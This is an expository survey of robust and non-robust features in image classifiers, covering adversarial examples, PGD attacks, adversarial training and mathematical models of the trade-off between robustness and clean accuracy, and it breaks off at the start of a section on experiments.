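# Robust and Non-Robust Features in Image Classifiers, and Why Removing Learned Features Can Cost Clean Accuracy

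## What counts as a feature, and when a feature is robust

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can switch the label a network returns, even on a picture it had classified correctly. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

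*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an influential explanation that attributes much of the cause of adversarial examples to the data. It argues that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label well, and that networks use these alongside the features people use, such as ears and tails. If that is right, these fragile patterns contribute to a network's accuracy, and a method that stops the network from using them may make it misclassify more ordinary pictures. How much accuracy falls, and what happens when the method also removes patterns that carry the meaning of a class, depends a good deal on how one defines a feature.

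### From pixels to a weighted vote

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) call the last layer before the decision the representation layer and treat each of its units as a feature. A unit's activation is a single number computed from the whole image.

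The final layer only weighs and adds. For a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, Ilyas and colleagues write the whole classifier as

C(x) = sgn( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

Here x is the image, f(x) is the value of one feature, w_f is that feature's weight, b is a constant, and sgn keeps only the sign of the total. A feature with a large value and a large weight can outweigh several weak ones, but enough weak ones together can outweigh it. With ten classes, the network computes ten totals and picks the class with the largest.

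Training sets the weights and, in the earlier layers, the features. A loss function measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training images, and training repeatedly adjusts all the parameters to reduce this loss. In the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, a feature matters only for how well it agrees with the label, whether or not a person could see the pattern behind it.

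Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker makes the most damaging change possible within a given limit, so it is defined only once that limit is specified.

### The perturbation budget

The limit is the perturbation budget, written ε, which is defined for a particular measure of distance between two images. The two most common measures are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value. With ε = 8/255, a common choice, the attacker may change all 3,072 values, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With ε = 0.5 on values that run from 0 to 1, the attacker may change one value by half its range and leave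 the rest alone, or change every value equally by about 0.009, a little over 2 of the 255 steps.

Both distances only approximate how similar two images look to a person. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses its set of allowed changes as a stand-in for "looks the same" and leaves better measures of perceptual similarity to future work. The choice of allowed changes matters because a feature can be robust under one set and fragile under another. For example, *Suppress and Diversify* (August 2026) defines robust features for fog, blur and similar corruptions, which alter the structure of the whole picture in a way that pixel-level noise does not.

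### Projected gradient descent

Attackers can't try every change within the budget, so they search. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Like training, it uses gradients of the loss, but it changes the pixels and keeps the network's parameters fixed. The version for the ℓ∞ distance works as follows.

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value, which tells whether raising or lowering that value would make the network more wrong.
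3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the harmful direction.
4. Project: if any value now lies further than ε from where it began, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and L for the loss under parameters θ,

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sgn(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget ε of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale and seven steps of size 2. A pixel value pushed in the same direction at every step would change by 14, so the projection limits the change to 8. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. For the ℓ2 distance, the attacker rescales the whole gradient to a fixed length before each step and shortens the total change if it exceeds ε. In a targeted version, the attacker picks a wrong label in advance and takes steps to lower the loss for that label.

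Mądry and colleagues tested the gradient search by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and found many different end points with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. These results suggest that the search works well but don't prove it. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* notes that gradient search gives only a lower bound on the worst possible loss. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and it tends to fall as attacks improve. For example, the 2017 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 50.0% accuracy against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

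To make robust accuracy figures comparable, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted AutoAttack in *RobustBench*. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, some of which use the network's gradients and some only its outputs. For almost every defence, it had given a lower robust accuracy than the original publication. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on classifiers for medical scans, and the accuracy of the ordinarily trained ones fell to 0.04% or less.

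### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images the procedure runs PGD against the network as it stands, keeps the correct labels, and then updates the parameters on the perturbed images instead of the originals. The next batch faces a fresh attack on the updated network. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a problem with two nested parts,

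min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of allowed changes and E is the average over the data. The inner part looks for the worst change δ, and the outer part looks for parameters that do well even so. A classical theorem of Danskin's justifies updating on the perturbed image when the loss is smooth. Real networks break its assumptions, but in the experiments the adversarial loss fell steadily all the same.

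In 2017 experiments, networks trained against the single-step attack at large perturbation budgets adapted to that attack but remained vulnerable to PGD. The experiments also showed that small networks trained against PGD sometimes returned the same class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. Resisting the attack therefore takes more capacity than classifying clean images.

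### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f from images to real numbers. A score for how furry a picture looks would qualify, and so would the output of one unit in the representation layer. They shift and scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1; otherwise a feature could look strong just because its values are large. The label y is again +1 or −1.

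A feature is **ρ-useful**, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The feature's value tends to have the same sign as the label. If it tends to have the opposite sign, −f is the useful feature.

A useful feature is **γ-robustly useful**, for some γ above zero, if

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed changes to x, and "inf" means using the change that most reduces the feature's agreement with the label, separately for each image. The feature must still agree with the label on average after these changes.

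A **useful, non-robust** feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Strictly, this means an attacker can push the feature's average correlation with the label below zero, so that it indicates the wrong class on average. People also use the term more loosely to include features whose correlation an attacker can only reduce to zero.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a feature worth +1 on every cat and −1 on every dog. If no allowed change can move it by more than 0.1, an attacker can at worst lower cats to 0.9 and raise dogs to −0.9. The feature's average agreement with the label then drops from 1 to 0.9, so it is robust. A second, weaker feature might have an average agreement of 0.3 and move by 0.5 under an allowed change. Under attack its agreement falls to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and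 it does harm. Ordinary training still has a reason to use both features, because both help on clean images.

For features that are simple weighted sums of pixels, this subtraction is exact. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that if a is the list of pixel weights, then

agreement under attack = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ

The numerator ‖a‖\* is the most that a change of size one can shift the weighted sum. The denominator ‖a‖_Σ is how much the sum varies from image to image. Features are fragile when real images differ little along them, because even a small push is then large compared with the natural variation. Recent work often starts from this idea. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) builds artificial data in which robust features have high amplitude and non-robust features have low amplitude and are more numerous, and describes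 this construction as an approximation of the original taxonomy.

Other papers use different tests, and these can classify the same feature differently. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) treats each feature as a small classifier and measures its accuracy instead of its correlation. It counts a feature as robust if an attacker cannot drive that accuracy to about zero. A feature with values of only +1 and −1 that stays right on 10% of attacked images would pass, but it is non-robust for Ilyas and colleagues because its average agreement under attack is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Mouton and colleagues use one perturbation per image, the one that most raises the whole network's loss, and evaluate every feature under it. This test is less demanding than finding a separate worst case for each feature. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial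 Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) counts a feature as non-robust if a perturbation can make its distribution of values nearly the same for both classes. Two classes can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart, so this criterion can disagree with any test based on averages.

### Two objections to the definition

Goh's formula also exposed a flaw in the definition. A mixture of two features can count as useful and non-robust even when all its predictive power comes from the robust one. Suppose one feature agrees with the label at 0.8 and an attacker can move it by 0.2, while a second feature, unrelated to the label, agrees at 0 and an attacker can move it by 3. If the two are uncorrelated, mixing them with weights 0.6 and 0.8 keeps the variance at 1. The mixture agrees with the label at 0.48, so it is useful. If the two features respond to perpendicular directions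 in pixel space, an ℓ2 attacker can move the mixture by about 2.4, so it is also non-robust. Goh contrasts this mixture with a feature made by adding up many fragile, weakly predictive signals, which is much closer to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

They conceded the point, in the paper and in their reply, but argued that their experiments rule out such mixtures as the explanation of their results. In one experiment, they perturbed each training image towards another class, chosen by a fixed rule, and relabelled it with that class. If networks relied on Goh's mixtures, the perturbation would change only the non-predictive part, and the predictive part would still indicate the original class. A network trained on these images would then learn the wrong association and fail on normal test images, but the trained network did not fail. This is a good argument for the empirical claim,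 but the definition still admits the mixtures. Goh called finding a definition that separates them from genuine non-robust features an open problem.

The other, more fundamental objection comes from Nakkiran (2019). *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* called the definition "vacuous" because every distribution of images has non-robust features under it. For any robust feature f, Nakkiran pointed out, there is a non-robust feature f′ that agrees with f on all the data. A feature is any function of the pixels, so it has a value for every possible grid of pixels, including the vast majority that no camera will ever produce. We can therefore define f′ to equal f on real images and −f on the slightly altered images around them. As long as those altered images do not occur in the data, f′ is exactly as useful as f, but a tiny change to an image reverses its sign. We therefore can't infer anything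 about the data from the existence of a non-robust feature until we specify which functions a classifier could plausibly compute.

Nakkiran added an example of fragility that came from overfitting and does not seem to be due to the data. The task is to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. But a standard network, trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of them, wrong labels included, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

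The published reply addresses Nakkiran's experiments but not his charge of vacuity. In it, Ilyas and colleagues say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. Engstrom and colleagues come closest to answering the charge in a clarification elsewhere in the same document. They grant that a given model need not learn a fragile but predictive function in the data, and that some such functions may be learnable only by certain architectures. This comes close to accepting half of Nakkiran's point, namely that the notion depends on the family of models.

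Later work has mostly taken that approach. Springer and colleagues discuss only units in a trained network. Tsilivis and Kempe derive their features from the mathematics of one particular network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) restricts the term to features of the data that correlate with the label. That restriction alone would not exclude the twin, but the paper also provides a practical test. Crawford and colleagues train several copies of the network from different random starts and measure how far a perturbation made for one copy shifts the average output of the others. A large shift indicates that the attack altered something that independently trained networks all use. If the average output barely shifts, the attack found a weakness specific to one network, which they call an adversarial bug. So the definition works well enough for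 features that networks have learned, but poorly as a statement about images in general.

### Robust, human-aligned and semantically relevant

The literature often treats robustness as a proxy for human alignment and semantic relevance. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as brittle and therefore incomprehensible to people, and Mouton and colleagues include uninterpretability in their informal definition. The formulas don't require this, because they define robustness by how much a bounded change to the input can affect a number computed from the feature. A feature is human-aligned if it responds to patterns that people also use to recognise the class, so alignment depends on people as well as the network. A feature is semantically relevant if it responds to the content that determines what people take the image to show.

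The three do not always coincide. Engstrom and colleagues mention a classifier that associates a green background with frogs and so labels a horse on grass as a frog. Changing each pixel's brightness by a few steps will not turn a meadow brown, so the feature is likely to be robust, but the grass is not part of the frog. Features that predict the label without belonging to the object are called spurious. A robust feature could also track a coarse statistic of the whole photograph that no person would use.

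Springer and colleagues describe non-robust features that respond to small, highly predictive parts of an animal, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Such a pattern may look meaningless by itself, but it is part of the animal and sits inside the larger shape to which a robust feature responds, a relationship called entanglement. They distinguish these features from non-robust features that respond only to artefacts of the dataset. Deleting non-robust features can therefore remove real evidence, such as the whiskers that help identify a cat, as well as shortcuts based on artefacts.

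### Three ways to remove a feature

Experimenters can remove a feature from the data by altering the training images so that the feature no longer predicts the label. They then train a network on those images in the ordinary way, as Ilyas and colleagues did after building a training set meant to contain only robust features. Because the training procedure is unchanged, any difference in the result must come from the images. The weakness of this method is that a new network can process the altered images in its own way, and Crawford and colleagues found non-robust features again in networks trained on such a set.

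Features can also be removed during training. The images keep all their patterns, but the loss penalises the network for relying on some of them. Adversarial training is the main example. Mouton and colleagues used a variant called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. A weight β sets the balance between the two terms. The features to remove aren't specified in advance. The network stops using whichever ones the attack can exploit, and it may learn new ones in their place.

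Finally, feature unlearning edits a trained model so that it no longer uses a given feature as evidence. The rest of the network then has to work with the remaining features, which were learned alongside the deleted one. Tsilivis and Kempe give an example using kernel machines, a simpler kind of model that approximates very wide networks. A kernel machine's output splits exactly into a sum of separate features, so one can keep some and drop the rest. When they kept only the robust features of an ordinarily trained model, the resulting classifier was still not robust. In networks they followed through adversarial training, by contrast, the features themselves changed, and the more robust ones gained weight.

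## Mathematical models of the accuracy cost

Nobody can list every feature inside a real network, so it is hard to predict how much clean accuracy will be lost by removing one. With artificial data the features are known, and the loss can be calculated exactly. Some of these calculations show that a robust classifier must lose some clean accuracy, while others show that it need not. The calculations differ in a few assumptions about the data and how training works.

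### One strong feature and many weak ones

The best-known model appears in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has d + 1 features. The first is strong: it equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d are weak, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose mean leans slightly towards the label:

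x₁ = y with probability p, −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, 1)

With η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. Averaging d of them keeps the mean at ηy but shrinks the variance to 1/d, so the average has the right sign with probability Φ(η√d), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With d = 10,000, this is Φ(3), or 99.87%. A classifier that uses only the weak features can therefore be more accurate than a strong feature that is right 95% of the time.

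An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature, which moves its mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have exactly the distribution of the other class, and the sign of their average matches the label 0.13% of the time. The strong feature takes only the values +1 and −1, so no change smaller than 1 can reverse its sign. The weak features are therefore useful but non-robust, and the strong one is robust.

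Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

To prove the bound, let A be the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose strong feature is right, and B its error rate on clean examples whose strong feature is wrong. The overall clean error is pA + (1 − p)B, which is at most δ. Take an attacked example from class +1 whose strong feature is right. The attack makes its weak features look like those of class −1, so the classifier can't distinguish it from a clean example of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. It answers +1 equally often on both kinds of example, and that answer is correct for the attacked ones and wrong for the clean ones. Averaged over both classes, its accuracy on attacked examples whose strong feature is right is B. By the same argument, its accuracy on attacked examples whose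 strong feature is wrong is A. Robust accuracy under this attack is therefore pB + (1 − p)A, which is largest when A = 0 and B = δ/(1 − p), and this gives the bound.

At p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, which is exactly the bound.

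The theorem covers every possible classifier, so neither more data nor a better training method would help. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) gives a more general version that doesn't require normal distributions. Suppose an attack can turn the weak evidence for each class into the weak evidence for the other, without changing a feature that predicts the class correctly with probability p > 1/2. Then any classifier with clean accuracy above p has robust accuracy below p.

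A second theorem shows that, for η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975, ordinary training produces a linear classifier with over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Under the same conditions, adversarial training produces a classifier with accuracy p on both. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the average score for the right label, but the attacker can then subtract ε, which is at least twice as large. Adversarial training therefore sets all those weights to zero, which lowers clean accuracy to p.

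Tsipras and colleagues tested whether real images behave this way by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Each pixel was one feature, with values between 0 and 1, and the ℓ∞ budget was 0.2. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a certain level. On the training images, the ordinary classifier had 98.4% clean accuracy and 13.7% robust accuracy, while the adversarially trained one had 94.1% clean accuracy and 76.1% robust accuracy.

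They then ranked the pixels by correlation and trained ordinary classifiers on only the top-ranked ones. Beyond a certain point, adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, as the model predicts. Ordinary training on a small set of well-correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training on all the pixels. The experiment covered only one easy pair of digits and classifiers that cannot combine pixels into new features. As Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge, some of the weak correlations may also be accidents of a finite sample. Ignoring those would not lower a classifier's accuracy on new images.

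### A worked removal example

The model also shows what happens when someone removes features a few at a time. Take p = 0.95, d = 100, η = 0.3 and ε = 0.6. The best classifier that uses the sign of the strong feature and k of the weak ones adds up the evidence from each:

score = 2.94 · sgn(x₁) + 0.6 · (sum of the k weak features)

The weight 2.94 is the logarithm of 0.95/0.05, and 0.6 is 2η. Once the label is known, the features are independent of each other, so the best weights for the remaining features stay the same whichever ones are removed. With a = η√k and b = 2.94/(2η√k),

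clean accuracy = p · Φ(a + b) + (1 − p) · Φ(a − b)

and replacing a with −a gives the robust accuracy. The last column of the table shows clean accuracy when the strong feature is missing as well.

| Weak features kept | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy without the strong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.4% | 7.3% | 98.3% |
| 25 | 97.9% | 28.7% | 93.3% |
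| 10 | 95.8% | 69.1% | 82.9% |
| 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 50.0% |

Removing the first 50 weak features lowers clean accuracy by about half a percentage point. Removing the next 25 lowers it by another 1.5 points, because fewer features remain to compensate for their loss. Robust accuracy rises slowly at first and increases most with the last removals. Stopping halfway would leave clean accuracy almost unchanged and the classifier still easy to attack.

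In the table, removing the strong feature lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points when all 100 weak features remain, by 13 points when 10 remain, and by 45 points when none remain. The drop therefore depends on what other evidence remains, and so on the order of removal. A small drop in clean accuracy does not show that the removed feature was unimportant or lacked semantic content. In this example, the strong feature is the only one that resists attack, yet removing it while all the weak features remain barely changes clean accuracy.

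Features in real networks don't satisfy the independence assumption. They share units and correlate with one another, so deleting one feature can leave the others badly weighted, and the accuracy loss before retraining can be larger than the values in the table.

### Vulnerability as a mismatch between two distances

The strong and weak features above are separate by construction. Ilyas and colleagues study a smoother case in which fragility is a matter of degree. Each class follows a normal distribution in several dimensions, with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the data spread in each direction. The best classifier is

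C(x) = sgn( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ )

The inverse Σ⁻¹ gives a direction more weight when the data vary little along it. In effect, the classifier measures distance in standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance), while the attacker's budget uses the ordinary ℓ2 distance. As in Goh's formula, the classifier is therefore vulnerable along directions with little spread.

Suppose a broad coordinate has class means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a narrow one has class means of ±0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The means are 2 standard deviations from zero along the broad coordinate and 3 along the narrow one, so the narrow coordinate is the better predictor. The classifier with the best clean accuracy, 99.98%, gives the broad coordinate a weight of 2 and the narrow one a weight of 30. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.6 can move the narrow coordinate by six standard deviations, which reduces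 this classifier's robust accuracy to 8%. A classifier that uses only the broad coordinate has 97.7% clean accuracy and 91.9% robust accuracy.

Robust training in this model finds a compromise. Ilyas and colleagues show that it learns the true means but replaces the covariance with

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, and λ falls as the budget grows. The formula adds artificial spread to every direction, and this makes the most difference where the real spread is small. With 1/λ set to 0.25 for illustration, the weights in the example change from 2 and 30 to about 1.37 and 0.98. Clean accuracy is then 98.6% and robust accuracy 93.0%, both higher than after deleting the narrow coordinate outright. Turning down a fragile feature can therefore be better than removing it, because it still helps in cases where the robust evidence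 is weak.

Another theorem links vulnerability directly to the mismatch between the two distances. If the total variance is fixed and the attacker is penalized in proportion to the size of the change, the attack adds the least loss when the data spread equally in all directions, which is when the two distances agree up to a constant factor.

### Distributions with no necessary cost

The same paper by Ilyas and colleagues also describes data for which robustness need not lower clean accuracy. In a two-dimensional example, one coordinate predicts the label but is fragile, and a boundary that ignores this coordinate is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Any standard loss still favours a boundary that uses the fragile coordinate, because the loss doesn't penalise fragility. Only robust training finds the better boundary, and clean accuracy stays at 100%. An ordinary classifier can therefore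 rely on a feature that it doesn't need for accuracy.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real image datasets are of this kind. They call a distribution r-separated if any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such data, they construct a classifier that makes no errors even when images are changed by up to r. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. An unmodified image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a change of size up to r, it is still within r of its own class and at least r from the others, so the classifier still picks the right class. The classifier's scores also change gradually, which matters because a classifier whose scores jump within a small neighbourhood is easy to attack.

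They then measured the separation in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images with different labels differs by 0.212 in ℓ∞ distance, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. In MNIST, the figure is 0.737, against a budget of 0.1. SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers) and a reduced version of ImageNet also pass the test once a few duplicated or very noisy images are removed. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

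The construction is sound, but the theorem concerns all images that could occur, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples. They argue that close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets. But a sample of 50,000 from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would almost certainly contain no close pairs either. With the numbers of the removal example, two examples from opposite classes lie within 2ε = 1.2 of each other with a probability below 10⁻²⁴, since they would have to be close in all 100 weak features at once. A classifier built around that sample could be perfectly accurate and robust on it, yet the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues would still limit every classifier on new examples. In high dimensions, then, a wide gap between sampled images does not show whether a trade-off exists.

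Their direct reply to the earlier theorem has a related problem. They point out that the theorem requires a budget at least as large as the difference between the class means in each weak feature, while real budgets are far smaller than the distance between images of different classes. These are different quantities, since two photographs can differ greatly in some pixel even though the average cat image and the average dog image differ only slightly along many faint patterns.

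Their training experiments are stronger evidence. An adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 classified about 93% of the attacked training images correctly, but only 43.5% of the attacked test images. The network could evidently represent a robust solution for the images it had seen, but that solution did not generalise well to new ones. They also tried dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by randomly switching off units during training. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Both could not have risen if the first network had already been at the limit of what the data allow. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise identifies generalisation as the difficulty in learning robust classifiers, and stresses the amount of training data.

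Other evidence suggests that a shortage of data isn't the whole explanation. When Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few images, most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the robust networks fell behind the ordinary ones. If a shortage of data were the only cause, the gap should shrink as data were added, at least eventually. Part of the present loss may come from poor generalisation, and some of it could remain even with unlimited data.

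### How training selects features

Ordinary training does not find a perfect robust classifier even where one exists. Two theories explain why, and they differ on what an ordinary network has learned.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, use the sparse coding model, long applied to images and speech. Each image is a combination of about k patterns from a much larger dictionary of d patterns, plus noise, and its label is the sign of a weighted sum of the patterns' strengths. A linear classifier has to give weight to every pattern, so an attacker can add a trace of each one to the image, and the d small effects add up to a large one. For images with an ℓ2 norm of about 1, the total change needed has an ℓ2 norm only on the order of 1/√d.

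A neural network can withstand larger changes than a linear classifier because its units have thresholds. A trace of a unit's pattern does not activate the unit, so an attacker gains nothing from the many patterns that are absent. Such a network can withstand changes up to nearly 1/√k. With d = 10,000 and k = 28, and ignoring constant factors, 1/√d is about 0.01 and 1/√k is about 0.19. No linear classifier can reach meaningful robust accuracy at the larger scale, however it is trained. The cost of robustness can therefore depend on the kind of classifier as well as on the data.

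In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, a robust network exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights in a direction that correlates with the label on average, which adds a little of every pattern to every unit. They call this a dense mixture. It does almost no harm on a clean image, because few of its patterns are present. An attacker can exploit the whole mixture by perturbing the image along all the patterns at once, and the same perturbation works on independently trained networks. They prove that ordinary training reaches nearly perfect clean accuracy but nearly zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training then removes the mixtures and keeps the main part of each feature, which they call feature purification. In their theory, this causes essentially no loss of clean accuracy.

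Measurements on CIFAR-10 support part of this account. In AlexNet and ResNet-34 networks, most units had similar weights before and after adversarial training, though both sets were far from their random starting values. But ResNet-34's clean accuracy was above 80% before adversarial training and above 65% after, while its robust accuracy rose from 0% to above 42%. If clean accuracy did fall, purification alone doesn't explain the drop.

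The theory implies that the fragile and useful parts of a feature are in the same unit of a trained network. Deleting the unit removes both, whereas removing only the fragile part would keep the pattern that identifies the class.

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, instead model an image as a set of patches. A few patches contain a strong robust feature of the class, such as an ear, and the rest contain a faint non-robust one, such as a texture. The perturbation budget is large enough to overwrite the faint feature but not the strong one. A network that relies only on the strong features and one that relies only on the faint features can both reach nearly perfect clean accuracy, but only the first is robust.

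Training finds the solution that uses whichever feature the network learns faster. Early in training, the weight on a feature grows in proportion to the cube of the feature's strength, summed over all patches. In the simulation, one patch has a robust feature of strength 2, and fifteen patches have a non-robust feature of strength 1. The sums are 2³ = 8 and 15 × 1³ = 15, so the weight on the non-robust feature grows faster. Once the network classifies the training data well using that feature, the loss is close to zero and little gradient remains, so the weight on the robust feature stops growing before the network has properly learned it.

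Adversarial training begins in the same way. Once the network starts relying on the faint feature, the attack begins to cancel it. An attacker with a budget of 1.2 can remove all of a feature of strength 1 but only 60% of one of strength 2, so the robust feature keeps growing and eventually dominates. In the simulation this change came after about 150 rounds of training, and until then clean accuracy was perfect and robust accuracy was zero.

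The proofs cover a two-layer network and a single-step attack. Li and Li also report the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but their test is partly circular. They used the representation layer of an adversarially trained network to build the images meant to contain robust features, so it is not surprising that other adversarially trained networks classified those images well.

The two theories make different predictions about feature unlearning. If Allen-Zhu and Li are right, an ordinary network already contains most of each robust feature, and carefully trimming away the rest should leave a working classifier. If Li and Li are right, an ordinary network has hardly learned the robust features, so removing the non-robust ones would leave very little, and clean accuracy would collapse until the network learned replacements through retraining. Tsilivis and Kempe's kernel experiment fits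 the second theory somewhat better, because the robust features of an ordinary model did not make a robust classifier on their own. However, kernel machines differ from the networks in both theories.

Fragility can also come from patterns that don't help at all. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. One direction in the data determines the answer, with variance γ, and d other directions are a nuisance, with variance 1. Gradient training that starts from zero builds its predictor out of the training examples, which leaves a residue of their nuisance components in the predictor. With γ = 100, d = 50,000 and 50 training examples, the paper's formulas give a lowest possible test error of 0.09 for such a predictor, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The residue barely affects the prediction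 on a random test input. But an attacker who changes the input along the residue can move the prediction by one standard deviation of the labels with a change of length only about 3.5, while the nuisance part of a typical input has a length of about 224. With 500 examples the required length rises to about 10, so more data make the predictor less sensitive to attack, but test error becomes low first. Removing the residue would improve accuracy here, because it contains no information about the answer.

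### Assumptions that force a cost

Whether robustness must reduce clean accuracy depends first on how accurate a classifier can be using robust evidence alone. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, that accuracy is p, so giving up the weak features need never lower accuracy by more than 1 − p. This is 5 percentage points at p = 0.95 and 0.1 points at p = 0.999. At p = 1, the theorem no longer sets any limit. The models in which robustness doesn't reduce accuracy all rely on some form of the assumption that robust evidence is sufficient. No theorem gives the value of p for photographs. People seem to recognise objects well without the fragile patterns, but Tsipras and colleagues note that networks outscore people on some benchmarks and may do so by using such patterns.

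The effect of removing weak features also depends on the size of the attacker's budget relative to the difference between the classes. In the removal example, an attacker with ε = 0.2 instead of 0.6 can only lower the mean of each weak feature in the direction of the right label from 0.3 to 0.1, so the weak features still favor the right label on average. A classifier that keeps all 100 of them but reduces their weights from 0.6 to 0.2 has 99.7% clean accuracy and 96.0% robust accuracy. The strong feature alone has 95% on both, so removing the weak features at this budget would lower both.

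It also matters that the perturbation is adversarial. For random noise, Liu relates clean accuracy A, accuracy under noise Ã, and stability A\*, the share of answers that the noise leaves unchanged. With two classes the relation is

Ã = A · A\* + (1 − A)(1 − A\*)

An answer is right after noise is added if it was right and stayed the same, or was wrong and changed. If A\* is above one half and stability stays the same, a more accurate classifier is also more accurate under noise, so there is no trade-off. This relation holds only if the noise is as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one, which is not the case when an attacker targets the right answers.

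The size of the accuracy loss depends on how one defines the true class of a perturbed image. Liu distinguishes relevant perturbations, which change the true class, from irrelevant ones, which do not. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, an ideal observer with access to every feature would usually choose the other class after the attack, because the weak features now favour it so strongly. Counting that answer as a mistake makes sense if the label describes what a person sees in the picture and the strong feature carries that content, but less sense if the weak features help define the class, as whiskers do for a cat. In that case, clean accuracy would be lost because the attacker's budget is large enough to alter real evidence about the object.

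## Experiments that train classifiers on altered images

Ilyas and colleagues altered training images so that only some of the patterns in them still predicted the label. They used trained networks to select those patterns because nobody can choose them directly. They then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. They built four altered training sets from CIFAR-10 and repeated the experiments on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

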